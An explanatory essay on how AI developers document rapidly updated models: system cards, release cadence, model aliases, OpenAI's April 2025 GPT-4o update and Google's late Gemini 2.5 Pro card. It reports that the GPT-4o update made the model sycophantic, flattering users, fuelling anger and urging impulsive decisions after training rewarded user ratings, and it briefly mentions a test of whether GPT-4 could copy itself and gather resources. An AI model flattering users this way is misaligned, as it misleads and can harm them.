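# Safety documentation for AI models that are released and updated rapidly

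## What system cards record and how models change between releases

A system card is a public report in which an AI developer describes what a model can do, how it was tested for safety and which safeguards surround it. Developers usually publish the card the day they launch the model. Google calls its version a model card, after the older format from which system cards developed. For the most capable language models, including OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, the card is usually the fullest public account of safety testing. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) observes that regulators, researchers and companies that build on these models increasingly treat these published evaluations as evidence of how the product behaves.

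Each system card covers one model at one launch, but the product keeps changing afterwards. A developer may retrain the model, rewrite the instructions it receives before every conversation, tighten a filter, or point an old model name at a newer model. The next launch may come three weeks later. Whether a card can describe a product that changes this quickly depends on what the card contains, how long its tests take, and what changes.

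### From model cards to system cards

The format began as a much shorter document. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone who releases a trained model attach a record of one to two pages. Makers of electronic components already shipped datasheets that gave each part's performance under different test conditions. People who adopted a machine learning model got very little comparable information, and its errors surfaced only once it was in use. In one of the paper's examples, commercial recognition systems failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT.

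The template by Mitchell and colleagues has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. They cared most about the quantitative analyses, where they wanted separate results for groups defined by traits such as age or sex, and for combinations of those groups, because an average can hide a failure that affects a few people. They filled in two example cards, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments.

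The "model details" section of the original template has a field for the version, where the developer states which version the card describes and how it differs from earlier ones. Readers can then check whether they have the latest version and match known bugs to the right one. The template therefore allowed for change, but it assumed that changes would come in discrete, named versions.

OpenAI widened the subject from the model to the system around it. In April 2022 it opened DALL·E 2, an image generator, to a limited number of trusted users and wrote one of the earliest system cards for that preview. OpenAI's later *DALL·E 3 System Card* links to it. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports on AI failures, includes a passage in which OpenAI presents "initial findings" on DALL·E 2's risks and its mitigations. OpenAI changed the product's safeguards within weeks of opening access.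 By 18 May, users had made over 3 million images and the company had improved its text filters, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022).

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, from March 2023, applied the format to a large language model. OpenAI covered usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse as well as the model's behaviour. It explored twelve risk areas, including false statements, privacy, cybersecurity, weapons and "risky emergent behaviors". An outside group, the Alignment Research Center, ran a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and concluded that it probably could not yet. Throughout the card, OpenAI compared GPT-4-early, which had minimal safety measures, with GPT-4-launch, which had the mitigations described in the card.

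Cards from 2026 keep this frame and rely more on comparison with a predecessor. Anthropic's launch post *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (30 June 2026) refers readers to the system card for a wider set of evaluations and reports that the model showed fewer undesirable behaviours than Sonnet 4.6 and much less ability at cybersecurity tasks than the current Opus models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) states that the safeguards rest on the same foundations as those of Images 1.5, so a reader who wants the whole account may also need the older documentation. OpenAI's addenda, short cards that report what changed since an earlier one, make that dependence explicit. Abraham and Bucknall found that, of nine developers that offer a public API (the interface through which other software calls a model), seven publish quantitative safety metrics and six publish safety comparisons between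 versions.

Cards have also grown longer, but very unevenly. Willison (2023), in *Tuesday, 14th March 2023*, put the GPT-4 technical report at 98 pages. The system card starts on page 41, so it is a little under 60 pages long. A July 2026 tally listed 319 pages for Claude Fable 5, 77 for GPT-5.6 and 26 for Gemini 3. The difference in length does not necessarily mean that Anthropic discloses twelve times as much as Google.

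A card's page count doesn't reliably show how much the developer has disclosed. Anthropic's 319 pages cover two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A developer that refers back to an earlier card, or puts its risk assessment in a separate document as Anthropic does with its periodic Risk Reports, shortens the card without withholding anything. Some cards are web pages with no fixed page count. Long passages may also contain little measurement. OpenAI warned that it had cherry-picked the sample outputs in the GPT-4 card to illustrate particular concerns, so they don't show how often the model produces such outputs. A two-page card of the original kind, with error rates for each group, could be more useful than twenty pages of transcripts. It is more informative to check whether the card specifies the exact version tested, whether the safeguards were switched on, and which results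 the developer carried over from an older model.

### How long the tests take

The evidence in a card comes from tests that take very different amounts of time. Automated evaluations are the quickest. A program sends the model a set of prompts, and classifiers or human reviewers grade the answers. For GPT-4, OpenAI built tests of this kind for hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice, partly to compare checkpoints faster. A checkpoint is a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, saved at one point in training. Once the prompts exist, running them again on every checkpoint takes little more than computing and grading. However, a fixed set of prompts finds only the problems that its designers thought to look for.

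Expert red teaming is slower. Specialists try to make the model fail in ways that only someone with their knowledge would think of or recognise. OpenAI engaged more than 50 of them for GPT-4, from fields that included chemistry, nuclear risk, law and healthcare. It began recruiting in August 2022, the month the model finished training. OpenAI guessed which areas carried the most risk, had them tested, added mitigations and repeated the process. The last dated test was on 10 March 2023, when OpenAI's own staff ran adversarial tests on GPT-4-launch. The company announced GPT-4 on 14 March.

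About seven months passed between the end of training and launch, and OpenAI, in the announcement that Willison quotes, said it spent six of them iteratively aligning the model. It tested the launch version internally four days before the launch. The outside experts had mostly worked with GPT-4-early and with precursors of the launch version, and OpenAI acknowledged that tests of several similar versions informed its analysis. Much of the evidence therefore came from models that the public never used, even though the testing period was unusually long and there was no rapid release schedule. Testers have to start before the model is finished if their findings are to change it, so developers need to state in the card which checkpoint each result belongs to.

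Trials with ordinary users take even longer, because people have to use the model while the developer observes. OpenAI's *GPT-4V System Card* (2023) covers the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. From March 2023, OpenAI worked with Be My Eyes, an organisation that builds tools for visually impaired people, on an assistant that describes the user's surroundings. It reported what it learned from early users alongside the results of expert red teaming. A stricter kind of trial compares people who attempt a dangerous or difficult task with the model's help to people who attempt it without. The organisers must recruit both groups and wait for them to finish, and more computing power won't shorten the trial if the task is several weeks of laboratory work.

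### How a deployed model changes

Abraham and Bucknall sort updates into three categories by where in the product they happen. At the model layer, the weights change through further training, distillation (training one model to imitate another) or quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision to make the model cheaper to run). At the system layer, the weights can stay the same while the developer changes what surrounds them. This layer includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions that precede the user's message), the classifiers that screen requests and answers, the routing rules that determine which of several models handles a request, the tools and search results available to the model, and the amount of computing it may use for an answer. The surface layer covers differences between a company's chatbot and its API, and products that swap one model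 for another in mid-conversation.

System-layer changes deserve more attention than they usually get. Google made Gemini 3.5 Flash generally available on 19 May 2026. On 24 June it added preview support for computer use, which lets the model operate browsers, phones and desktops, and a detector for prompt injection (hidden text that hijacks a model's instructions). The model kept its name, but a safety tester would have had new kinds of harm to consider. On 24 November 2025, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*, the Claude app began to summarise earlier messages when a conversation neared its length limit. Past that point the model works partly from a summary, so results from long-conversation tests run without this feature would apply to a different product.

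Two products can differ only in their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is open only to participants in trusted access programmes. OpenAI also applied extra filters to certain cybersecurity requests when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Romanian news report *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026), and said it was expanding a programme that gives vetted security specialists tools with fewer restrictions. If a developer later loosened or tightened such a filter, the risk to the public would change even though the model's weights stayed the same.

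Developers also change products for some users before others. In an A/B test, the developer sends a share of its traffic to a candidate version and compares the results. During a gradual rollout, two people on the same plan can also have different systems under one product name. Anthropic began such a rollout on 16 September 2026, when it merged its chat and agent products for paying subscribers.

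All of these examples come from dated public announcements, so none is a silent update, which Abraham and Bucknall define as a change that the developer does not disclose with a named version and an effective date. Outsiders who suspect a silent update can have trouble confirming it. In *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates*, the nonprofit research group tairc imagines a public agency that tests a model on Friday, repeats the test on Monday and gets materially different answers. The cause could be new weights, a redirected name, a revised safety policy, altered tool access, random variation or a flaw in the agency's test. In 2023, researchers disagreed about how to interpret such differences. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences in behaviour. Some of the generated code seemed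 less executable, but it performed better once the researchers corrected superficial formatting. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that public discussion of the study had confused a change in behaviour with a loss of capability.

Which model a person is using depends first on the name they call. A snapshot is a fixed version with an identifier that is meant to always point to it, such as `gemini-1.5-flash-002`, which Google released in September 2024. An alias is a name that the developer can redirect to a different model. Google switched `gemini-flash-latest` to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash on 21 January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May, so programs that used the alias got a new model each time without any change to their code. Checkpoints often have no public identifier, although OpenAI labeled one `GPT-4-early` in its system card.

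A preview is a model that the developer offers before declaring it final. Google released `gemini-3-pro-preview` on 18 November 2025. On 9 March 2026 it shut that model down and redirected the name to `gemini-3.1-pro-preview`, so the version number in the old name no longer matched the model.

Model names without "latest" or "preview" in them can also be redirected to a different model. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's changelog, includes a notice dated 2 November 2026 that requests for `gemini-2.5-pro` will go to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model from a different product line, from 1 December and be billed at that model's prices. Anthropic's dated identifiers refer to fixed versions, according to tairc, but Abraham and Bucknall list the undated `claude-sonnet-4-6` as an alias. Users can't tell from the form of a name like `claude-sonnet-5` whether it is a fixed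 version or an alias.

### The pace of releases

Launch dates give a rough measure of how often developers need a new card. The table lists language models, newest first, with the number of days since the same developer's previous launch in brackets. Anthropic's dates come from its release notes and, for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, from its *Announcements*. Google's come from its changelog and, from November 2026, Releasebot's copy of it. The table counts each Gemini model once, on the day it first became available to developers through the API. OpenAI's column covers only the GPT-6 generation. Its earliest date comes from AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026), its most recent from Playtech's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026), and the rest from the release list on OpenAI's *Research* page.

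| OpenAI (GPT-6 generation) | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| 17 Nov 2026: GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (22) | 9 Nov 2026: Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (33) | 12 Nov 2026: Gemini 4 Hydrogen (2) |
| 26 Oct 2026: GPT-6.1 Terra (27) | 7 Oct 2026: Claude Haiku 5.5 (9) | 10 Nov 2026: Gemini 4 Carbon (28) |
| 29 Sep 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol (7) | 28 Sep 2026: Claude Sonnet 5.5 (6) | 13 Oct 2026: Gemini 4 Argon (41) |
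| 22 Sep 2026: GPT-6 Sol and Luna (19) | 22 Sep 2026: Claude Opus 5.5 (21) | 2 Sep 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash (20) |
| 3 Sep 2026: GPT-6 Astra | 1 Sep 2026: Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (39) | 13 Aug 2026: Gemini 3.7 Flash (23) |
| | 24 Jul 2026: Claude Opus 5 (24) | 21 Jul 2026: Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite (63) |
| | 30 Jun 2026: Claude Sonnet 5 (21) | 19 May 2026: Gemini 3.5 Flash (77) |
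| | 9 Jun 2026: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (12) | 3 Mar 2026: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite preview (12) |
| | 28 May 2026: Claude Opus 4.8 (42) | 19 Feb 2026: Gemini 3.1 Pro preview (64) |
| | 16 Apr 2026: Claude Opus 4.7 (58) | 17 Dec 2025: Gemini 3 Flash preview (29) |
| | 17 Feb 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6 (12) | 18 Nov 2025: Gemini 3 Pro preview (54) |
| | 5 Feb 2026: Claude Opus 4.6 (73) | 25 Sep 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, new previews |
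| | 24 Nov 2025: Claude Opus 4.5 (40) | |
| | 15 Oct 2025: Claude Haiku 4.5 (16) | |
| | 29 Sep 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | |
| **Median gap: 20.5 days** | **Median gap: 22.5 days** | **Median gap: 29 days** |

The gaps between releases have been shrinking. Anthropic's median fell from 40 days for its first seven gaps to 21 for its latest seven, and Google's fell from 58.5 days for its first six to 23 for its latest five. The three companies together made 14 launches in the eleven weeks from 1 September to 17 November 2026, two of them on the same day.

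OpenAI's median is the least reliable of the three because it rests on only four gaps. All the medians also depend on what counts as a launch. On 7 October 2026 OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 to ChatGPT users worldwide with a new interface. This may have changed more people's experience than any other event in OpenAI's column, but the table omits it because it introduced no newly named model. The table also omits specialised models. Between 26 August and 22 September 2026 Google released models for transcription, video, music, live voice and speech synthesis on five separate dates, in addition to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The launches that the table does include did not necessarily involve newly trained models, and they range from small, cheap models to each company's most capable.

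Competition is one plausible reason for the hurry. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. It found that the lead on this index changed hands 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. A developer that delays a finished model for two more months of testing can therefore typically expect someone else to take the lead before it launches.

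OpenAI tested GPT-4 for seven months. In the seven months to 9 November 2026, Anthropic launched models on ten dates. Anthropic could still be testing each model for at least as long as OpenAI tested GPT-4, since a company can test several models in parallel and start on early checkpoints long before launch. But the more a company does this, the more its slow tests describe a related model or an earlier version of the one people end up using.

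Automated evaluations fit easily into a three-week gap between releases, but the model behind an API name may change before a long human trial ends. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and by 8 October, 56 days later, it was sending all requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Researchers who had started a ten-week study through the API on launch day would have finished it on a different model.

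## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 as ChatGPT's flagship model and kept retraining it under the same name. In April 2025 one of these updates made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and then published an unusually detailed account of how it trains, tests and announces such changes. The company reserved system cards for "big new launches" and considered this update fairly subtle, so users received little more than a short entry in the release notes.

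### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI started rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of its two explanations. That Friday, chief executive Sam Altman announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Neowin (2025) reported that OpenAI was not sharing new benchmark results because the improvements were hard to quantify. By Saturday, Altman had admitted that the model "glazes too much" (slang for excessive flattery) and promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

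OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night staff changed the system prompt to limit the damage quickly. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, suggested that a prompt would have only a limited effect because fine-tuning had put the sycophancy into the model's weights. On Monday 28 April OpenAI began to restore the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Free users had the old version back by Tuesday, and Altman said paying users would get it later that day, as The Decoder reported.

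A person who used "GPT-4o" throughout that week could therefore have talked to three configurations: the older model, the new model, and the new model with a revised system prompt. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* have entries for the update on 25 April and the rollback on 29 April, but not for the prompt change on 27 April, which OpenAI described five days later in its long explanation.

OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, right after the rollback. It wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. It also wrote that no single default personality could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week, so it would let users choose among several. OpenAI introduced four optional personalities alongside GPT-5 in August 2025 and separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm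 that December. These options made the product harder to document, because each setting may make it behave differently from the configuration OpenAI tested.

OpenAI published a longer explanation on Friday 2 May. Simon Willison, an independent developer, had criticised the first post as "relatively thin". His *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) likens the second to a good postmortem after a service outage.

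### How OpenAI made the update

OpenAI calls its regular revisions of ChatGPT's models mainline updates. Each one involves new post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on large amounts of text into an assistant. OpenAI first trains the model on good example answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, several reward signals score the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The choice of signals and their relative weights affect how the final model behaves.

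OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one model. In April it combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. In its early assessment, OpenAI found that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but it believed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the problem worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

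OpenAI's two explanations leave some doubt about how new its use of the thumbs data was. It first described such ratings as part of how it normally teaches its models, then called the signal an addition in this update. Willison was surprised that this seemed to be the first such use of the ratings, since OpenAI had been collecting them for a couple of years.

In this update, several adjustments that had each passed their own tests produced a noticeably different model once OpenAI combined them. This is a problem for any document that carries old results forward, such as the short addenda that developers often justify by saying that little has changed since the last full card.

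### Why the review passed it

OpenAI's review included offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality on fixed datasets. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, in what they informally call "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered malicious use and high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI tested for severe risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons only in potentially frontier models, and it used red teaming for those models and for risky new product surfaces. Finally, OpenAI ran a small A/B test.

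The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. No evaluation in the deployment process tracked sycophancy, even though the Model Spec explicitly discourages it and OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the deployment process. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI chose the positive test results over this subjective unease and launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

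The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data it had just added to training. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them more and then do well in a test that counts those ratings. Testing with more users would have made the result more precise without removing this bias.

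### What users could read at the time

In the release notes for 25 April, OpenAI wrote that it had optimised when GPT-4o saves memories and improved its problem-solving in science and mathematics. It also listed "subtle changes to the way it responds", meant to make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes. The entry doesn't mention the new reward signal, any evaluation result or any known weakness. The entry for 29 April gives sycophancy as the reason for the rollback and links to both explanations. Since the second explanation appeared on 2 May, OpenAI must have edited the entry at least three days after its date. Such edits can mislead readers who rely on a changelog as a record of what the developer disclosed and when.

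OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024. That count probably excludes the April update, because OpenAI's separate changelog for models, *Model Release Notes*, lists five earlier general updates to GPT-4o, on 12 August, 3 September and 20 November 2024 and on 29 January and 27 March 2025.

The five entries vary a lot in detail. In January 2025 OpenAI gave the model's new knowledge cutoff, named benchmarks on which the model had improved and warned that it would use more emoji. In September 2024 the company wrote one sentence about uploaded files and memory. When it updated the smaller GPT-4o mini in November 2024, it said which users would get the new version but not what had changed. None of the five GPT-4o entries reports a safety test.

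OpenAI had explained in August 2024 why its descriptions of model updates were so thin. It wrote that it would have liked to say exactly how the new model's answers differed, but that measuring and communicating such differences in detail was still an open research problem. In its report on the April update, The Decoder cited a similar earlier statement and OpenAI's description of model updates as an "artisanal, multi-person effort".

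Changes in a model's tone are hard to document because developers have no agreed measure of tone, and users can't tell from a list of training changes what to expect. But OpenAI also left out facts it already knew, including that it had added user ratings to the reward and that some testers had doubts.

In March 2025 OpenAI released its GPT-4o update to software developers under the alias `chatgpt-4o-latest` and said that a dated version would follow within weeks. On 26 April The Decoder wrote that the alias still pointed to the most recent ChatGPT model, but Neowin had reported that the April update was not yet available through the API. Developers who used the alias could not tell from OpenAI's release notes for 25 April whether their users were talking to the sycophantic version.

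OpenAI has continued to offer moving names. It announced `gpt-5.1-chat-latest` in November 2025, and an October 2026 entry in its API changelog included the notice "The underlying model snapshot will be regularly updated."

### The promises of May 2025 and what followed

In the explanation of 2 May, OpenAI promised to announce updates to ChatGPT's models proactively, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain known limitations when it announced incremental updates, as it did for major launches. It also said it would treat behaviour problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It would add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process. Willison thought the release notes were the most significant of these measures.

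The table shows how OpenAI documented some later changes. The o4-mini entry comes from the model release notes and the rest from the ChatGPT release notes.

| Date of change | Change | Behaviour described | Limitations or test results given |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 June 2025 | New o4-mini snapshot | None until OpenAI rolled it back on 6 June | Rise in content flags, given as the reason for the rollback |
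| 7 June 2025 | Advanced Voice | More natural intonation, continuous translation | Occasional drops in audio quality, rare unintended sounds |
| 13 June 2025 | ChatGPT search | More comprehensive answers, fewer repetitions | Longer answers, stray reasoning text, occasional mistakes |
| 15 August 2025 | GPT-5 personality | Warmer, with small acknowledgements | No increase in sycophancy on internal tests; no figures |
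| 3 October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant | Better recognition of distress | As good as GPT-5 Thinking on such questions; no figures |
| 10 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 thinking time | None until 4 February | Unintended reduction of one setting, admitted on 4 February |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant system prompt | More conversational, adapts tone to context | None |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured tone, key information first | None |
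| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Better follow-up tone, fewer teaser phrases | None |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Easier to read, fewer bullet points | Canvas editing tool no longer available |
| 6 August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | More reliable facts, more focused answers | None |

OpenAI has partly kept its promise to announce subtle changes. Ten days after making the promise, it disclosed a change to GPT-4o's system instructions meant to make the model call the image generator when users wanted a picture. The entries of January and March 2026 cover a rewritten personality prompt and a change to a few stock phrases, adjustments that a developer could easily leave out.

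OpenAI clearly failed to keep this promise with the o4-mini snapshot, which it deployed about a month later without mentioning it in either changelog. It disclosed the snapshot on 6 June 2025, less than a week after deploying it, when it rolled it back because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. The snapshot was only meant to adjust the length of answers. As in April, a change with a modest aim had a side effect that OpenAI discovered after deployment, although this time its own monitoring caught it.

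Another undisclosed change lasted longer. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a question at its Standard and Light settings, because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. By mistake it also shortened Extended, the setting for people who want more thorough reasoning, while the model name and the setting's label stayed the same. OpenAI disclosed both changes on 4 February, 25 days later, when it restored Extended.

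These examples are known only because OpenAI eventually reported them. The release notes omit any changes OpenAI never disclosed, so nobody can use them to work out what share of its updates it announces.

Users also have to check two changelogs. The ChatGPT release notes leave out the image instruction and the o4-mini rollback, while the model release notes leave out the warmer GPT-5 personality of August 2025 and the GPT-5.6 update of August 2026.

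OpenAI's reporting of limitations started well and then declined. In June 2025 it listed "known limitations" for voice and search, some of them quite specific, such as the voice model's potential to produce sounds that resembled adverts, gibberish or background music. It also listed limitations for o3-pro, a slower and more reliable version of o3, but these were missing product features, and for safety it referred readers to the o3 system card. None of the 2026 entries in the table gives a known weakness in the updated model's answers. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it wrote that benchmarks don't always capture problems of tone, relevance and conversational flow. It had given much the same explanation for its vague release notes in August 2024.

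The promise to block launches over behaviour is the hardest to check, since a launch that OpenAI cancels early may leave no public trace. The best evidence in the release notes is the entry of 15 August 2025. Users had found GPT-5 too reserved, so OpenAI made it warmer, which carried an obvious risk of repeating the April mistake. OpenAI reported that sycophancy had not increased, according to the same internal evaluations that it had described in the GPT-5 system card. By then it had the test that it had lacked in April, had used it on an update between major launches, and had tied the result to a published card. (OpenAI's later addenda took this approach further.)

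The August entry has weaknesses too. OpenAI gave no figures, so readers can't judge how large an increase the tests would have detected. It also defined sycophancy as "excessive flattery that can feel insincere", whereas its broader description in May included fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, which are more dangerous. The tests may cover those effects as well, but OpenAI didn't say so.

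### Whether a system card would have helped

A full system card would probably have made little difference in April 2025, because OpenAI had no sycophancy test to report. The offline evaluations had generally looked good, and the safety evaluations that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users. A card in the usual format would have listed good results and might have given users false confidence. Users noticed the flattery within a couple of days without a card. The most useful remedies, a sycophancy evaluation and a rule that lets behaviour problems stop a launch, changed the review rather than its documentation.

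However, a card would probably have described the changes in training, including the new signal from user ratings. Flattery is a foreseeable result of rewarding a model for pleasing its users, so outside researchers who read about that signal on launch day would have known what to test for. This would not have prevented the launch, but people outside OpenAI could have spent less than a week guessing at the cause.

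A card could also have exposed the missing test, but only if its format required OpenAI to cover a fixed list of topics. OpenAI's Model Spec already included a principle against sycophancy. If the card had required a result for each principle, the entry for sycophancy would have been empty, and someone might have asked why before the launch. Developers currently choose which results to include in a card, and readers can easily overlook a missing test.

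It is less certain that writing a card would have changed the decision to launch. A manager who has to publish the sentence "some expert testers found the model slightly off" may take the testers more seriously, but nothing in OpenAI's account shows that this would have happened. Documenting such updates would at least have been manageable. OpenAI made a major update to GPT-4o about every two months, and each would have needed only a few pages on what had changed, which tests OpenAI had repeated and what its testers had said.

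The objection is much weaker for later updates, because OpenAI has had sycophancy evaluations since at least August 2025. On 24 June 2026 it updated GPT-5.5 Instant, then the most-used model in ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote that the model should adapt more effectively when users "push back on an answer". That is an improvement when the user is right, but a model that gives way more readily when the user is wrong is more sycophantic. OpenAI may well have checked for this before the launch, but the entry for this update contains no sycophancy result. One sentence like the one OpenAI published in August 2025 would have been enough to tell users.

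## Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro preview and its late model card

OpenAI did not write a system card for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it considered the change too small. A month earlier, Google had launched a new flagship model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, without a model card because it considered the launch "experimental". Anyone could use the model, and Google claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Critics accused Google of breaking promises to governments. Much of the dispute was about whether a model has been released if its developer calls it experimental or a preview.

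### From launch to open letter

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental available on 25 March 2025. PauseAI, an activist group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, reports in its timeline *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* that anyone could use the model for free from that day. Within days, Google also opened it to non-paying users of the Gemini app. The table lists the main steps that followed.

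| Date (2025) | Event | Days since launch | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | 0 | |
| 2 April | Google tells Fortune that a safety report is "forthcoming" | 8 | 8 |
| 3 April | Google's head of product for Gemini says an experimental release has no card yet | 9 | 1 |
| 16 April | Google publishes a six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 22 | 13 |
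| 28 April | Google adds a mention of external testers to the card | 34 | 12 |
| 6 May | Google releases a new preview and redirects the old one's name to it | 42 | 8 |
| 9 May | Google revises the card again | 45 | 3 |
| 18 June | Google's technical report on the 2.5 family is online by this date | 85 | 40 |
| 27 June | Google revises the card for the final model | 94 | 9 |
| 29 August | PauseAI publishes a letter from 60 UK parliamentarians | 157 | 63 |

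The explanation of 3 April came from an interview with TechCrunch. By 16 April Google called the model a preview, although PauseAI considers it essentially the same as the experimental model. In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported for Fortune that the 16 April model card contained no detailed red-teaming results. The card also didn't mention external testing. Twelve days later Google added a reference to "third party external testers" but did not name them.

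PauseAI could document that edit because the Internet Archive had saved the card before and after it. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives only the date of its latest update. Google had warned readers that cards may change as the model improves. Such changes are reasonable for a preview, but they leave readers with the same problem as OpenAI's edited release notes.

### The redirected preview name

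On 6 May Google released a second preview, `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06`, with stronger coding. Requests for the first preview, `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25`, now went to the May model. One developer posted the API's response to a request for the March version, and the model version field contained the May name.

Developers complained at length on Google's forum, mainly in a thread titled *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*. Its opening post conceded that Google's documentation allowed the company to change or remove preview and experimental models without notice. Google's cloud terms also offered the preview "as is" and possibly with limited support, according to a copy of the documentation page *Gemini 2.5 Pro*.

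The developers objected more narrowly to Google's use of a dated name for a later model. Google's documentation did not cover names that contain a date, and developers had learned from OpenAI and Anthropic to treat a dated name as a fixed snapshot. They saw no reason to put a date in the name if "03-25" could refer to the 6 May model. They asked Google either to restore the March model or to promise that it would redirect only names containing "latest" to newer models.

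Some of the harm they described was practical. One developer wrote that requests had gone from 20 seconds to more than five minutes because the new model spent far more tokens on reasoning before it answered. Another would have preferred the old name to stop working, since a program that fails outright is easier to diagnose than one that behaves differently. The developer of an app for trauma survivors wrote in *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering* that critical support for its users was vanishing without warning. These are individual reports that nobody checked independently. But the last one concerns a change in what a model will discuss, and a model card should help developers anticipate such changes.

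The redirect also disrupted outside testing. According to the forum thread, the team behind Aider, a coding benchmark, found that it had miscalculated the cost of running the March model but could no longer correct the figure, because the name now pointed to a different model. On a test of recall over long works of fiction, the March and May previews suddenly had almost the same score, so anyone comparing them by name alone would have concluded that little had changed. The original model, still available under a third name, `gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25`, kept its much higher score.

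One participant in the thread objected that the March preview had never been stable and that holding previews to the standard of finished products was unrealistic. Another asked what the others had thought "not for production" meant. The original poster replied that nobody was asking for production guarantees, only for a name to keep referring to the same model. He added that public benchmarks rely almost exclusively on previews and experimental models, because final versions can arrive months later. This is a good argument for stable names, and it also means that most outside evidence about a new model comes from the period when Google felt least obliged to document it.

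Google had announced the redirect that the developers called silent. A separate thread, *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025), quotes the company's blog post on the new preview, which said the old version "now points to the most recent version (05-06), so no action is required". This was not a silent update under Abraham and Bucknall's definition, because Google named both versions when it made the change. But Google gave no advance notice, and it presented the replacement as a convenience to people who may have chosen the March model deliberately.

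Google also applied the change unevenly. Later in the *Urgent Feedback* thread, developers described a test on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. They fixed the settings that make a model's answers vary, sent requests to both dated names, and compared the text, the probabilities of individual words and the token counts. The results clearly differed, so during those weeks `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` apparently still led to the March model on Vertex AI, while it led to a different model on another Google service.

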